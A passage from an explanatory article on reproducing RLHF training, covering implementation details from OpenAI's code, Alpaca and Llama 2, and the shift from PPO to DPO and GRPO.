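Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that affect the result, many of which they found in OpenAI's code from 2019 and 2020. The most instructive one concerns how a summary ends. The reward model is trained to score a text only at its end marker, so its score for a summary without one is meaningless. OpenAI's program always generates 48 tokens and discards everything after the first end marker. If there is no marker, it apparently replaces the score with −1, which trains the summarizing model to finish within 48 tokens.

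No single source explained all of this. Huang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, found the relevant steps in the 2020 code, and inferred the −1 from the 2019 work. They also warn against the common shortcut of using the end marker as filler to pad short texts to a standard length. The training program ignores filler, so it would ignore the end markers too, and the model would never learn to stop.

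Another detail is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO divides the probability that the updated model gives an answer by the probability from before the update. This ratio should start at 1, but with dropout the same model gives a different probability each time, so the ratio is wrong before any learning has taken place. OpenAI had turned dropout off in 2019, and Huang and colleagues did the same.

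In one case, the paper and the code seemed to disagree. The final layer of a reward model starts as small random numbers. Stiennon and colleagues gave the spread of these numbers as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the network, but their code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. Huang and colleagues call this a typo. The two formulas agree if the printed one gives the variance, the square of the standard deviation. A programmer who took it as the standard deviation would have started with numbers about 45 times too small in a network of width 2,048.

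A team that had only the InstructGPT paper could have lost weeks to problems like these. The paper's tables of settings do not replace a program that people can run and inspect, and the programs that helped Huang and colleagues were public before InstructGPT.

### Alpaca and Llama 2

Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used no reinforcement learning. Its developers fine-tuned a small Meta model on instructions and answers that they had generated with text-davinci-003. They needed no labelers, reward model or PPO. But OpenAI had used all three to train text-davinci-003, so Alpaca learned indirectly from human data that OpenAI had withheld from the InstructGPT paper. Kilcher and colleagues argue that generated datasets like this are limited in complexity, creativity and quality, which is partly why they turned to volunteers.

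Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) described RLHF more fully than the InstructGPT paper had. Meta collected more than a million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the model in several rounds, at first fine-tuning on outputs chosen by best-of-n and later adding PPO. Meta could draw on everything OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had published, so its report is not evidence of independent discovery. But the report gave teams starting after July 2023 a detailed alternative to the InstructGPT paper.

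### What has replaced PPO and human comparisons

PPO was the most expensive step to copy, and many developers have since dropped it. A widely used replacement is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the result that, under a KL penalty, the best model's probabilities are proportional to $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting model. Turned around, this gives the reward as

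$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Put into the pairwise loss of 2017, $c(x)$ cancels out, leaving

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The language model trains directly on this loss, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. Training still requires the comparisons and normally starts from a supervised model.

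Huang and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries and found that it identified the preferred summary less accurately than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes. One of their explanations can be checked using their setting of $\beta = 0.05$. To predict a preference with a probability of 0.73, the two rewards must differ by 1, so the model has to multiply the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. For a 30-token summary, that means nearly doubling the probability of every token. A reward model can produce the same difference by adjusting its final layer.

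DPO nevertheless spread quickly. Huang and colleagues list Zephyr and two large models, Tulu and Mixtral, among those that developers trained with it.

TRL, which Hugging Face now maintains, has followed these changes. SourcePulse's *trl by huggingface*, a third-party summary, lists separate trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and a newer reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value function. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer instead of a model of human preferences. In other cases, a language model can compare the answers, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*.

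The three steps are still the standard description of RLHF. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with the pairwise loss and the KL penalty in the same form as in OpenAI's early papers. In practice, supervised fine-tuning is the step developers have kept most, since those who use DPO or GRPO usually begin with it too.
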